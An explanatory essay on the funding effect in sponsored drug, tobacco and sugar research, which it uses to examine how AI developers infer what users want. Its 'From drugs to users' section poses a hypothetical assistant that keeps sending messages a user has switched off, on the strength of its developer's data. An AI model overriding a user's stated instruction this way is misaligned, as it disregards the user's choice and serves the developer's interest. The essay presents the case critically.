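# The funding effect in industry-sponsored research and what it implies for companies that study their own users' preferences

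## The funding effect and how companies infer what users want

The funding effect is the statistical tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. Social scientists first noticed it in the mid-1980s, when they compared trials of related drugs and found that the results varied with the source of funding. In *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), the science policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky traced the term to those comparisons and listed tobacco and chemical toxicity among the other fields with the same pattern. The term refers only to a correlation, and most of the dispute over the effect is about what causes it.

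Companies also study their own customers. A video service tests which menu keeps people watching, and the developer of an AI assistant studies which answers people prefer. Companies act on this research, though much of it never appears in a journal. The stakes are higher with an assistant, because the developer may cite a finding about what users want to justify doing something other than what a user asked. The long record of sponsored research on drugs, tobacco and food suggests what could go wrong with such findings, though the two kinds of research differ in important ways.

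### Conflicts of interest

*Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) quotes the standard definition of a conflict of interest, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1993. Thompson defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, typically money, tends to influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest more than it should. The primary interest is what the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study.

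In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine softened "tends to" into "creates a risk". In the committee's view, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Identifying one is a judgment about the situation rather than the person, so "I would never let money affect my work" does not answer it. The committee avoided judging motives for practical reasons. Research involves too many small decisions for an outsider to reconstruct why someone made them, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. The committee also rejected the argument that people should judge the work and ignore the money, because most people who depend on a study cannot check it, and those who can may only manage to do so after the harm is done. It considered most secondary interests legitimate, and even desirable, as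 long as they remain secondary.

### Measuring the effect

Researchers could not easily sort studies by funder until authors began to name their funders. The *New England Journal of Medicine* introduced a disclosure policy in 1984, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed a year later. Since then, researchers have usually collected the trials in an area of medicine, divided them into industry-funded and other, and compared how often each group favours the product, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes. Krimsky reports that in 2000 Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues found that trials with non-profit funding split almost evenly, with 47% favouring the new treatment and 53% the standard one. When a profit-making organisation had paid for all or part of the trial, 74% favoured the new treatment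 and 26% the standard one. By 2003 there was enough of this work for *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, by Bekelman and colleagues, to review 37 studies of financial ties in biomedicine.

Researchers usually express the difference as a risk ratio or an odds ratio. An invented example has 200 published studies of some product:

| Who paid | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total |
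|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Someone else | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The risk ratio is one proportion divided by the other, here 75% over 60%, or 1.25, so a manufacturer's study is 1.25 times as likely to come out favourable. The odds ratio divides the odds instead. The odds of a favourable result are 75 to 25 (3) in the top row and 60 to 40 (1.5) in the bottom row, so the odds ratio is 2. A value of 1 means no difference for either ratio. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio lies much further from 1 than the risk ratio, so anyone who reads an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely" will overstate the effect. Djulbegovic's percentages give a risk ratio of about 1.6 and an odds ratio of about 3.2. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device trials found a risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions.

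### What could produce the same table

The invented table doesn't show why the rows differ. Suppose the manufacturer ran 125 studies, of which 75 came out well and 50 badly, the same 60% success rate that everyone else had. If it withheld 25 of the bad ones, the published record would match the table exactly. This is selective publication, releasing welcome results and withholding unwelcome ones, and it can happen even if every published study is flawless. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine worked no better than a placebo.

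The table would look the same if the manufacturer had published everything but tested only products that had already done well in the laboratory, because its products might then be better on average. Krimsky took this possibility seriously. As Hicks summarises the argument in *The Funding Effect* (2013), a drug goes through a long development process before it reaches a clinical trial, which may weed out the weak and dangerous candidates. Companies may also test a drug on slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, for whom it really does work better. In a 2003 review of the evidence, Joel Lexchin and colleagues also allowed that companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they already think are superior.

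Other explanations put the cause inside the study. The crudest is distorted conduct, such as altering data or omitting side effects. More often the cause is design bias, in which the sponsor makes a legitimate choice of question, comparison, measure or time span that also makes a welcome result more likely. For example, a company can test a generous dose of its own drug against a weak dose of a rival's. Hicks, drawing on the philosopher Kevin Elliott, gives a subtler case, in which researchers demand strong statistical evidence before they call a product harmful but accept weaker evidence before they call it beneficial. Either threshold is defensible on its own. Choices made before any trial begins matter too, since a company that sells pills will ask which pill works but seldom whether talking therapy would work better.

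A whole field can become biased even if every researcher in it stays honest. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years, while others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Companies funded the quick method. The funding did not change Morganroth's views, but it let researchers who shared them publish more, write the textbooks and sit on advisory panels, and their measure became the default. When another early enthusiast, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death.

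Holman and Bruner use the term "industrial selection" for companies funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results the funder likes. In their simulation, twenty researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds half the time, and a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers count successes in slightly different ways, so the drug looks better to some of them. The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor the drug, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of whoever runs the most trials. The more the company spends, the less often the group settles on the right answer. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to select and its money does no harm.

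Krimsky concluded from the range of possible causes that the funding effect is a symptom, and that social scientists should not make bias their default explanation. Sismondo disagrees, arguing that the gap between industry-funded and other research must come from industry, since there is no reason to think that non-industry money skews results in any consistent direction. That may be so, but the argument does not rule out the better-products explanation, in which nobody skews the results. To rule that out, researchers need comparisons that hold the product fixed, or a list of every trial a company ran. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that the phrase "industry bias" is unhelpful because the damage comes from particular mechanisms, such as a bad comparison or a missing result, that can spoil anyone's research. This seems right as advice on how to read a single study,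 but it is less useful to a reader who cannot see the mechanism and knows only who paid.

### From drugs to users

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they say, what they do, or a model that predicts what they would choose. It can go wrong, as in a hypothetical case where a user turns off an AI assistant's proactive messages, those it sends unasked. The assistant keeps sending some of them because its developer's data suggest that similar users end up glad to get them. The developer earns more when the messages stay on, because people who receive them come back more often and are more likely to keep paying. In an override like this one, the assistant acts against a user's stated instruction because a model predicts that the user would want, or later endorse, something else.

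Assistants of roughly this kind are already on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run continuously, watch a user's work and suggest or complete the next step (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A month later, Dots could send proactive updates by text message (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*). Neither journalist describes a Dot that ignores a user's settings, and Keverenge notes that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

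The most direct evidence of what people want is what they tell the company, whether by switching off the setting or by answering a survey. But the developer chooses the survey questions, and the same person might well say yes to "Was yesterday's reminder useful?" and no to "Should we message you after you have told us not to?" The developer also decides whom to ask and when. If it surveys current users after three months, it will miss anyone who deleted the app in irritation after one month.

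Behaviour looks more objective, and companies have a great deal of data on it. They usually study it with A/B tests, which show randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what they do. Random assignment makes these tests good at establishing that a change caused more clicks, but they don't show whether more clicks mean happier users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company with no thought of profit can get this wrong. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may infer that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

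Their model gives the user two selves. After each item on a platform, the reflective self wants to go on with probability *q*; once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability *p* of making the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. The user therefore sees on average 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective self wanted, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) that it did not. Suppose *q* is 0.9, each wanted item is worth 1.5, and the time spent on any item is worth 1. With *p* at 0.5, the average session runs to 11 items and leaves the user 4 units better off (15 − 11). If the platform switches to more gripping material and *p* rises to 0.9, the average session runs to 19 items and leaves the user 4 units worse off (15 − 19). An analyst who looked only at session length would record a gain of more than 70%, at least until the user realized what was happening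 and quit.

How long a test runs can matter as much as what it measures. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook's data scientists described an experiment in which some users received far fewer notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, but after a year they were using it more than the others and were more satisfied. Fewer notifications turned out to be good for both the users and the company, but a team that stopped the test after a few weeks would have concluded the opposite. For the developer in the invented case, a short test is also more likely to make the messages look better.

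The third kind of evidence is a prediction from a model that the developer trains on what other people said or did and applies to this user. Someone has to decide what the model should predict, which people count as similar, and how sure it must be before the assistant acts. Instagram's engineers built a model that picks out the notifications with the largest extra effect on each user. Meta (2022) reported that the model cut the number sent with no decline in engagement, and counted this as an improvement in users' experience. It may have been, but the team says it measured engagement. A developer can likewise see that similar users open the messages and conclude that they are glad to get them. In the invented case, the switch is the only direct evidence of this user's wishes, and all the opposing evidence concerns other people.

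When a company's conclusion about what its users want is biased in the company's favor, it is a self-serving inference, whether or not the bias is intended. The explanations for the funding effect also apply here. The developer may have chosen a favorable measure, shelved a test with the opposite result, or promoted analysts whose methods kept showing that people like messages. Or the messages may really be good, and most users may be glad to get them, just as a drug company's drug may really be the better one.

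The developer's finding is harder to assess than a drug trial for two reasons. First, Thompson's definition fits a professional whose judgement might be swayed by outside money, whereas here the company that profits also designs the study, analyses it and acts on the answer. Much drug research is closer to this than it looks, since, as Sismondo points out, companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most of the trials they sponsor. Second, outsiders can seldom run experiments on a company's users, so there are usually no independent studies of the same messages to show whether the results would be less favourable. The developer might still be right about this user, so the remaining question is how much weight its finding deserves against the user's own instruction.

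## Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

Drug research is the easiest place to study the funding effect. Thousands of trial reports list their funders, rival companies often test the same two drugs against each other, and regulators keep records of unpublished trials. Researchers have used this material to measure the effect and to test the most charitable explanation, that companies pay for trials of better drugs.

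### The pooled evidence

Two reviews from 2003 measured the gap. In *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, Bekelman and colleagues combined eight articles covering 1,140 studies and found an odds ratio of 3.60 for conclusions favouring industry. Lexchin and colleagues, who looked only at research paid for by drug companies, pooled 18 comparisons and found an odds ratio of 4.05, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.98 to 5.51. Seven of the 18 concerned economic studies of whether a drug is worth its price, so the pattern extends beyond trials of whether drugs work.

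Poor methods do not seem to explain the funding effect. Of the 13 studies in Lexchin and colleagues' review that graded research quality, none found industry-funded research to be worse, and four found it better. But the usual quality scales assess things like proper randomisation and blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug), and a study can score well on those even if it compares drugs unfairly. For example, the company that marketed the antifungal drug fluconazole funded research comparing it with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly.

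The largest review comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The current version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* dates from 2017 and draws on 75 papers, which by Sismondo's count compared more than 8,000 trials. It reports its findings as risk ratios:

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
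|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

These figures are much smaller than the ones from 2003 partly because they are risk ratios rather than odds ratios. If 60% of independent studies favour a drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 means 86% of industry studies do, which is a risk ratio of only 1.4. Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 would put the industry share at 76%.

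The 0.83 in the table means that industry studies were 17% less likely to draw a conclusion that matched their own results. Some of the slant therefore seems to enter when the results are written up. The review's result on harms is largely inconclusive because the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is consistent with a large effect in either direction. Lexchin and colleagues do include a stark case, though, in a set of 13 studies that asked whether newer contraceptive pills cause more blood clots than older ones. All four industry-funded studies found no higher risk, while eight of the other nine found one.

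Cochrane concluded that industry trials have a bias that the standard checklists for judging trials cannot explain. The industry trials did as well as the others on most checklist items and better on blinding, so the checklists do fail to explain the gap in results. That alone doesn't prove bias, because we would also see well-run trials with good results if companies had better drugs to test.

### Comparing like with like

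The raw gap mixes trials of different drugs, in different patients, against different alternatives. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports that among trials of biologic drugs, which manufacturers make from living cells, 85% of those with industry funding met their main goal, against 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller when trials were grouped by what the drug was compared with. It was 85% against 71% in trials that used another active drug, and 89% against 80% in trials that used a placebo or nothing. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 of the trials had no industry funding, so the split left too few to show whether the effect had disappeared.

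A better approach is to compare trials within the same meta-analysis, a study that pools trials of one treatment for one condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that made this comparison, covering 2,725 trials. It divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a value below 1 means the commercial trials make the treatment look better. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

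The average combined two groups of studies that the researchers had planned to compare, and their results differed. Studies that sorted trials by whether a company had paid gave 1.06, which indicates no exaggeration. Studies that asked whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88, an exaggeration of about 12%. If this holds up, the danger comes from a company's influence over the design, analysis or reporting, and funding without that influence may do little harm. The researchers want the result confirmed because it differs from most earlier work.

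The same four researchers and many others have also built a larger database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary figure of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96) from its largest component. In cardiovascular medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01, but 88% of the trials had industry funding, so the comparison group was probably too small to reveal a difference.

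These estimates are much less alarming than an odds ratio of 4, but they can miss some bias. When two companies sell competing drugs, each may fund trials that favour its own. Splitting sponsors into "commercial" and "other" groups the two companies together, so their biases can cancel out. To detect this bias, researchers have to know which drug each sponsor was selling.

### Trials of rival drugs

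Heres and colleagues (2006) examined sponsored trials of schizophrenia drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They collected the abstracts of 30 manufacturer-sponsored trials that compared one newer antipsychotic directly with another. They replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", masked the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsor which drug came out ahead. The physicians always agreed on the winner, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts they chose the sponsor's drug. The proportion was almost the same in peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21).

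When different companies sponsored trials of the same two drugs, the trials also tended to contradict one another, each favoring its sponsor's drug. Companies funding only excellent drugs wouldn't explain this, since olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone overall. But it could be better in one respect and worse in another, so the result depends on which respect a trial measures. For example, a company whose drug causes little weight gain can run a trial that measures weight gain.

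Heres and colleagues searched the full reports for other choices that might have favored the sponsor's drug, and found many involving doses. By the mid-1990s there was good evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more movement problems without more benefit. In some trials its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses, and several allowed up to 12 mg. Olanzapine's competitors often capped it at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. A drug whose dose must be raised slowly is also at a disadvantage in a short trial, because patients may not reach the full dose before the trial ends.

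Other choices concerned patients and statistics. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its rivals arrived, so a trial could enrol people for whom it had already failed. Few reports stated whether such patients had been excluded. Some trials were designed to show only that the sponsor's drug was not meaningfully worse than the competitor. In two of them, a drug could meet that standard with just over 60% of the competitor's effect.

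Most of this is mild design bias. Heres and colleagues thought that most of the problems were subtle and that the sponsors had not set out to mislead anyone. They acknowledged that they had no proof that any of these choices changed a result, since that would require repeating the trial with the choice reversed. For the dose problem, they suggested letting the competitor propose the dose for its own drug. Blinding also seems to matter. A later study of the same class of drugs, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, excluded trials in which doctors or patients knew which drug each patient was taking, because those trials had favoured the sponsor.

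The choice of measure can have a similar influence. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* divided trials from 2013 to 2015 into those that measured how patients fared and those that used a surrogate outcome, a stand-in such as a laboratory value. When trials measured how patients fared, those with for-profit funding reported somewhat larger effects than the others (odds ratios of 1.50 and 1.27). The difference was much larger when trials used surrogate outcomes (3.72 against about 1.6). The heart-rhythm drugs described earlier looked good for years on surrogate outcomes.

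### Same drugs, different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom used contradictory results from different sponsors' trials to measure the funding effect. In 1993 Wyeth brought out the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's bestseller Prozac. Over the next decade and a half, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared the two drugs, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with different funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials of the same two molecules with the same standard outcomes.

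Three trials are too few to prove much about this pair, so Oostrom looked at many pairs. Earlier researchers had gathered all the double-blind trials they could find of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Oostrom obtained most of the original reports and classed a drug in a trial as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had paid for the trial, had an author on the paper, supplied the report through its website, or appeared among the authors' declared interests. The main analysis uses 509 published trials.

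The method is a difference in differences. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug improved by at least half, against 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials that did not involve the manufacturer, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is 16 minus 2, or 14 points. Subtracting the placebo group's result matters because patients in both groups did better in the sponsored trials.

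To combine all the pairs, Oostrom fits a regression, which in simplified form is

*y* = *α* + *β* × *Sponsor* + *G* + controls + error

Here *y* is a drug's advantage over the placebo in its trial, or over the weakest drug if there was no placebo, on a common scale. *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's company was involved and 0 if it was not. *G* is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, so paroxetine against placebo has one baseline and paroxetine against Prozac has another. The baseline includes both the drug's real quality and the weakness of what it was tested against. *β* therefore measures how much a drug's advantage changes when its company is involved and the pairing stays the same.

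Oostrom's estimate of *β*, the effect of sponsorship, is 0.17 standard deviations, or about 49% of the average lead of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to beat the others in their trial by a statistically significant margin (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to come first (the average was 39%).

The effect varies across kinds of trial in a way that fits the idea that incentives are at work. It was 39% when industry trials were compared with trials that had no company behind either drug, and 83% when the trials being compared had different companies behind them. An academic team has no particular reason to make either drug look good, but a rival manufacturer has a reason to make the first company's drug look bad. This may partly explain why Nejstgaard and colleagues found so little effect when they grouped all commercial funders together.

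The estimate comes mainly from antidepressants, and for antipsychotics alone the effect is smaller and not statistically significant. Weighting trials by their number of patients reduces the effect to 0.10, about a third of the average lead of 0.30, so the effect seems to be smaller in large trials. Sponsored trials also tend to come about four years earlier, which could inflate the estimate. A drug may reach the market partly because of lucky early results, in which case later trials will look worse whoever pays for them. When Oostrom adjusted for how long the drug had been approved, the estimate fell from 0.17 to about 0.14, and it was much the same in trials published after approval, so luck may account for some of the effect but probably not most of it.

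Differences in drug quality explain only part of the funding effect. Oostrom finds that companies fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do. They also test those drugs against less effective alternatives. Both facts widen the raw gap between industry and independent trials, which makes raw comparisons misleading. Neither can explain the 49% figure, which comes from comparing trials that tested the same drug against the same alternative.

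### Trials that nobody saw

Comparing trials of the same drugs still doesn't show how sponsorship changes the result. Oostrom first tested whether trial design explained the effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, dose, number of patients and how ill the patients were at the start, though patients in the sponsored trials were slightly older. Adjusting for all these features reduced the estimated sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Oostrom also used the features to predict how well each drug should do in each trial, in case companies had picked conditions that suited their own drug. The predictions accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

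The 4% estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain nearly half of the effect. The data also leave out much that a sponsor can influence, including how closely staff monitor patients and how willing patients are to keep taking their pills. The method also excludes one of the most important design choices, which is what to test the drug against. The dosing problems that Heres and colleagues found were in antipsychotic trials, which make up only about a quarter of Oostrom's data.

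What happens after a trial ends appears to matter more. The clearest evidence is in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that went badly. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for a report of each trial.

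| The FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing papers or the journals had turned them down.

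The middle column of the table shows that a trial can be published and still mislead. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up, describe two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine in which the drug did not clearly beat the placebo. Both were published only in a single paper that pooled their results. The combined result was statistically significant only because the paper changed the original method of handling patients who had dropped out. The abstract featured this result, while the separate results of the two trials did not appear until the fifth page of the results section.

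The follow-up covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that reporting had improved. Of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, seven (47%) were published as not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published trials still overstated the drugs' effect, but by 0.05 on the usual scale for effect sizes, down from 0.10. All the trials of the two newest drugs had been reported properly, whereas five unfavourable trials of vilazodone, another of the four, had never been published. Between the two groups of drugs, journals and then Congress had begun to require companies to register their trials. Turner and colleagues think this played a major role in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped.

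Nearly all of these trials were part of companies' efforts to get drugs approved, so they can't show whether independent researchers leave fewer failures unpublished. Oostrom compared sponsored and unsponsored drugs, using 77 unpublished trials that earlier researchers had found. For a sponsored drug, a result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points. For an unsponsored drug, the increase was about 3 points, which may be due to chance.

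Oostrom then estimated how much of the 49% effect would disappear if every trial were visible. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, 23% had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one with visible results. To represent the missing trials, Oostrom added copies of the known unpublished ones. Adding one copy of each cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the effect falls by about half. If every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four, and all the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

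The claim that selective publication explains most of the effect depends on unpublished trials. The ones researchers found may be unusual, and the margins of error are wide. Still, the direction agrees with the FDA's records, and Oostrom also found a smaller sponsorship effect after many journals made registration a condition of publication. If FDA decisions respond to trial results as strongly as the data suggest, removing the sponsorship effect would have lowered the approval rate for the drugs in the sample from 77% to 70%, or two fewer drugs.

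### Sound tests and missing ones

Even if each published antidepressant trial was sound, the collection could still be misleading because so many failed trials were missing. The same can happen to the assistant's developer in the earlier example, which believes that users are glad to get messages they have switched off. Suppose the messages have no effect on satisfaction, and various teams run 40 A/B tests on them over a few years. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test will show a significant benefit by chance, and about one will show significant harm. The team with the good result presents it, and the other teams move on without presenting theirs. The developer can then cite a large, properly randomised experiment in which the messages appeared to raise satisfaction. Making each test bigger would not help, because the false-positive rate is the same at any sample size.

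A drug company has to compile its failed trials for the regulator, whereas a software team may never write up a test that found nothing. The developer's managers might then see the same favorable selection of results as the public and sincerely believe it, even if nobody hid anything.

The developer's choice of comparison needs the same scrutiny as a drug company's choice of rival drug. A test may correctly show that people prefer a new kind of message to an older, more irritating one, but that is little evidence of whether someone who switched the messages off would rather have none. To judge the developer's claim, an outsider would need to know how many tests the developer ran on the messages, the results of all of them, and whether any included a group that got no messages.

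## Tobacco and sugar research on whether the product does harm

A drug company has to show that its product works, so an unclear trial result is a failure. But a company whose product may be dangerous, such as cigarettes or soft drinks, can keep selling it as long as the evidence of harm looks unsettled. Notes from a 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry describe a plan for teams of scientists around the world who would "keep the controversy alive" over second-hand smoke. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* takes this and much of its other evidence from the millions of internal documents that tobacco companies had to release after American states sued them.

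### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, yet review articles continued to disagree. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews to find out why. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

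Barnes and Bero then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a review changes the odds of a given conclusion while the other features stay the same. Bero gives the results:

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio for concluding "not harmful" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry affiliation | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | under 0.1 to 67.5 |
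| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| About lung cancer | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| About heart disease | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The 88.4 is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities, and Bero's own chapter describes it as "about 90 times more likely". The raw proportions, 94% and 13%, differ by a factor of seven, still far larger than the difference in the drug trials. Affiliation was the only feature clearly associated with a review's conclusion, but the confidence interval for quality is so wide that the regression can't rule out an effect of quality.

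Differences in product quality cannot explain this gap, since all the reviewers were writing about the same thing, tobacco smoke. But we cannot tell from the regression whether the money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out people who already doubted the danger.

There was some room for honest doubt about secondhand smoke. A large European study published in 1998 estimated that the risk of lung cancer was 16% higher for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher for those exposed at work. Increases that small are hard to separate from the effects of other differences between people. Philip Morris tried to increase the doubt by lobbying European officials to disregard any relative risk below 2 (less than a doubling). That rule would have excluded a 16% increase however many studies confirmed it.

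### How tobacco companies chose the questions

In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. They told the public that it would fund independent research on smoking and lung cancer, but Bero reports that the companies described it in internal documents as a public relations effort. The council had a board of respected scientists, but from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". According to a company lawyer's memo from 1978, one purpose of such projects was to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. Law firms also paid directly for research on stress, low-protein diets and genetic factors in lung disease, all of which offered explanations other than tobacco for smokers' illnesses.

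Three companies founded a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. Scientific advisers reviewed one set of its projects, and tobacco executives chose another. In the first set, 70% of the projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it, and few examined its health effects. Low exposure figures could support the industry's claim that non-smokers breathe in too little smoke to matter.

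A study of other indoor pollutants may be excellent science, but some of what the tobacco industry did was plainly dishonest. Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany found that the smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales, and the company kept this finding unpublished. The laboratory did publish a study linking lung cancer to green tea.

Tobacco companies paid for a study in Japan meant to undermine an influential 1981 paper on second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Their law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had not known about the publication, used the full data set to show that the consultant had left out data that didn't fit and that including it changed the conclusion.

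### Soft drinks and sugar

Few industries have had to release their internal documents as tobacco companies did, so research on food relies mostly on comparing published articles. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers judged each article's conclusion without knowing who had funded the work, and a third classified the funders without knowing the conclusions.

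The clearest difference was among studies that gave people a drink, or exposed human tissue to it, and measured the response. Katan (2007) reports in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that none of the 16 such studies with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, whereas 7 of the other 19 did. Across all types of article, the odds ratio for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion was 7.61. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.27 to 45.73, because only 76 articles had either purely industry funding or none from industry.

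Lesser and colleagues could not tell what caused the difference. The articles varied too much for a useful comparison of their quality, and different funders may have paid for research on different questions. Every article funded only by industry was about the funder's own product or a competitor's.

Reviews that address the same question are easier to compare. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, found 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, making 18 conclusions in total. Five of the six conclusions by authors with ties to food companies were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other twelve (risk ratio 5.0, confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34).

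The one exception among the six reviews had ties to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. All five reviews with ties to sugar or soft drink interests, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and the American Beverage Association, found no clear link. This makes the pattern stronger, but two of the five had the same lead author, so they aren't fully independent. The reviews also drew on different sets of studies, and some on both sides left out research available at the time.

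Four of the six reviews received company money for the review itself, and three of those four stated that the company had no part in selecting studies or interpreting them. If those statements are true, the funding effect can appear even when the sponsor does not interfere in the review.

Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had results in favour of sweeteners, compared with one of 23 without industry funding. All four reviews funded by competing industries, such as sugar, came out against sweeteners. The numbers are tiny, but as in the comparisons of rival antipsychotics, the conclusions varied with what the sponsor was selling.

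### A paid review of heart disease

The best-documented case in nutrition began with the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade body. MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists* (2016) says that by the 1960s the foundation had noticed a growing number of reports that sugar was a worse source of calories than other carbohydrates. Its research director, John Hickson, recommended that the industry pay for its own studies. "Then we can publish the data and refute our detractors," he wrote.

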